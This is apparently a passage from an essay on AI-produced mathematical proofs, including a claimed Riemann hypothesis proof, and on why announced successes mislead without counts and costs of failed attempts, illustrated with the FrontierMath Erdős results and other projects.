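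Other mathematicians expect the explanation to follow. Tao said the proof would take time to digest, but at least there is a human author to ask. Maynard said it could rank among the greatest results in the subject once mathematicians understand it properly. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, had combined many familiar ideas. At first glance, he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof was completely different.

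There has already been some progress. Rubinstein is expanding his 15 steps into a draft that is 265 pages so far, and there are two other written accounts of more than 1,000 pages each. AI wrote much of the two longer accounts, and no one has yet reviewed either in full. On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, taking three outside results as given. If that extension is correct, people can build on the proof before they fully understand it, which would be unexpected given Cohn's argument. But people using AI tools would still have made the extension, and it is little evidence of whether the ideas will help mathematicians in other fields.

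### One success out of how many?

Readers can accept a proof without knowing about the system's failures, but those failures matter a great deal to anyone who treats the proof as evidence of ability. Suppose one laboratory chooses an open problem, gives it to its system and gets a proof. Another laboratory tries 1,000 similar problems with its own system and also gets one proof. If both laboratories announce only their success, their systems look equally capable.

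The full records would look very different. If the second system could solve more than about 0.5% of such problems, it would have less than a 5% chance of solving so few. By the same standard, the first system's rate is at least 5%. This suggests that the first system is at least ten times as likely to solve the next problem.

One success in one attempt is convincing only if we would also have heard about a failure. If 1,000 laboratories each try one problem and each has a 0.1% chance of solving it, at least one will probably succeed, and any that does can truthfully report that it solved the only problem it tried.

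Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) criticizes much of the public evidence because "successes are announced and failures are not", and because the number of attempts and the compute often remain undisclosed. On October 6, for example, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). That is an extraordinary number of results, but the success rate depends on how many problems the company tried. The rate would be about three-quarters if it tried 500 problems and less than 1% if it tried 50,000.

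This suspicion applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. As Mowshowitz points out, people had named it in advance as a test of AI more often than any other problem, so nobody picked it afterwards for being easy. Anthropic had also published a failed attempt on it in August. The suspicion applies slightly more to the August result, since Claude was aiming at the full hypothesis and announced something else it found along the way. A search that can stop at any interesting result has more chances to succeed than one with a fixed target. But mathematicians had been trying to raise the 41.6% figure for decades, so Claude did not invent an easy target.

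### Projects that publish their failures

A fairer test fixes the list of problems beforehand and reports every outcome. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) did this with 68 open conjectures from the collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

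A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. The 68 attempts had a total budget of about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per success. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the researchers did not count it because it cost $405. They had metered Astra at about half its actual price, which let it spend more than they intended.

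They then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. The table covers all the attempts they reported, except those at seven unsolved conjectures that they did not attempt repeatedly.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (colouring graphs) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (sets whose subsets have different sums) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
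| 548 (trees inside graphs) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (graphs that avoid a given pattern) | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 | none |

The average score of 3% combines very different results across the conjectures. Astra solved two of them on every attempt, so a single attempt would have been enough, and solved three others on only some attempts, so repeated attempts helped. The 172 failures show that the rest are harder for Astra, but at most five attempts at each is too few to tell much about any one conjecture.

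The prices of individual proofs would be very misleading without the cost of the failed attempts. A press release could truthfully say that Astra had proved conjecture 571 for $617, but the whole project used more than $220,000 of compute to solve five conjectures, or about $44,000 each.

Some technical papers also leave failed attempts out of the costs they report. *h1* (2026), which describes an automated theorem prover, averages cost only over the groups of attempts that produced a proof, to match how an earlier system reported its results. It does count the failures in its success rates. Suppose ten groups of attempts cost $100 each and two of them produce a proof. The average cost of a successful group is $100, but the total for all ten is $1,000, or $500 per proof.

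Success rates from different projects are hard to compare because they depend so much on the choice of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two other projects that reported their failures. One ran AlphaProof Nexus, a proof-searching agent, on all 353 Erdős problem statements then in a public Lean collection, and it settled nine. Many of the 353 were much less important than Bloom's 68, and some of the nine were only parts or variants of a problem.

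The other project, First Proof, used ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. At least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of them. A system's chances are much better when a short proof certainly exists, so this result does not imply that the four systems together could solve 70% of open problems.

Failures also take more work to identify when people have to do the checking. First Proof relied on 30 expert referees to judge 39 written solutions, with two or three referees for each. Google DeepMind ran an AI system on a wide range of Erdős problems and had people grade 200 of its candidate solutions. Only 13 of these (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026), so people also had to read 187 that were not.
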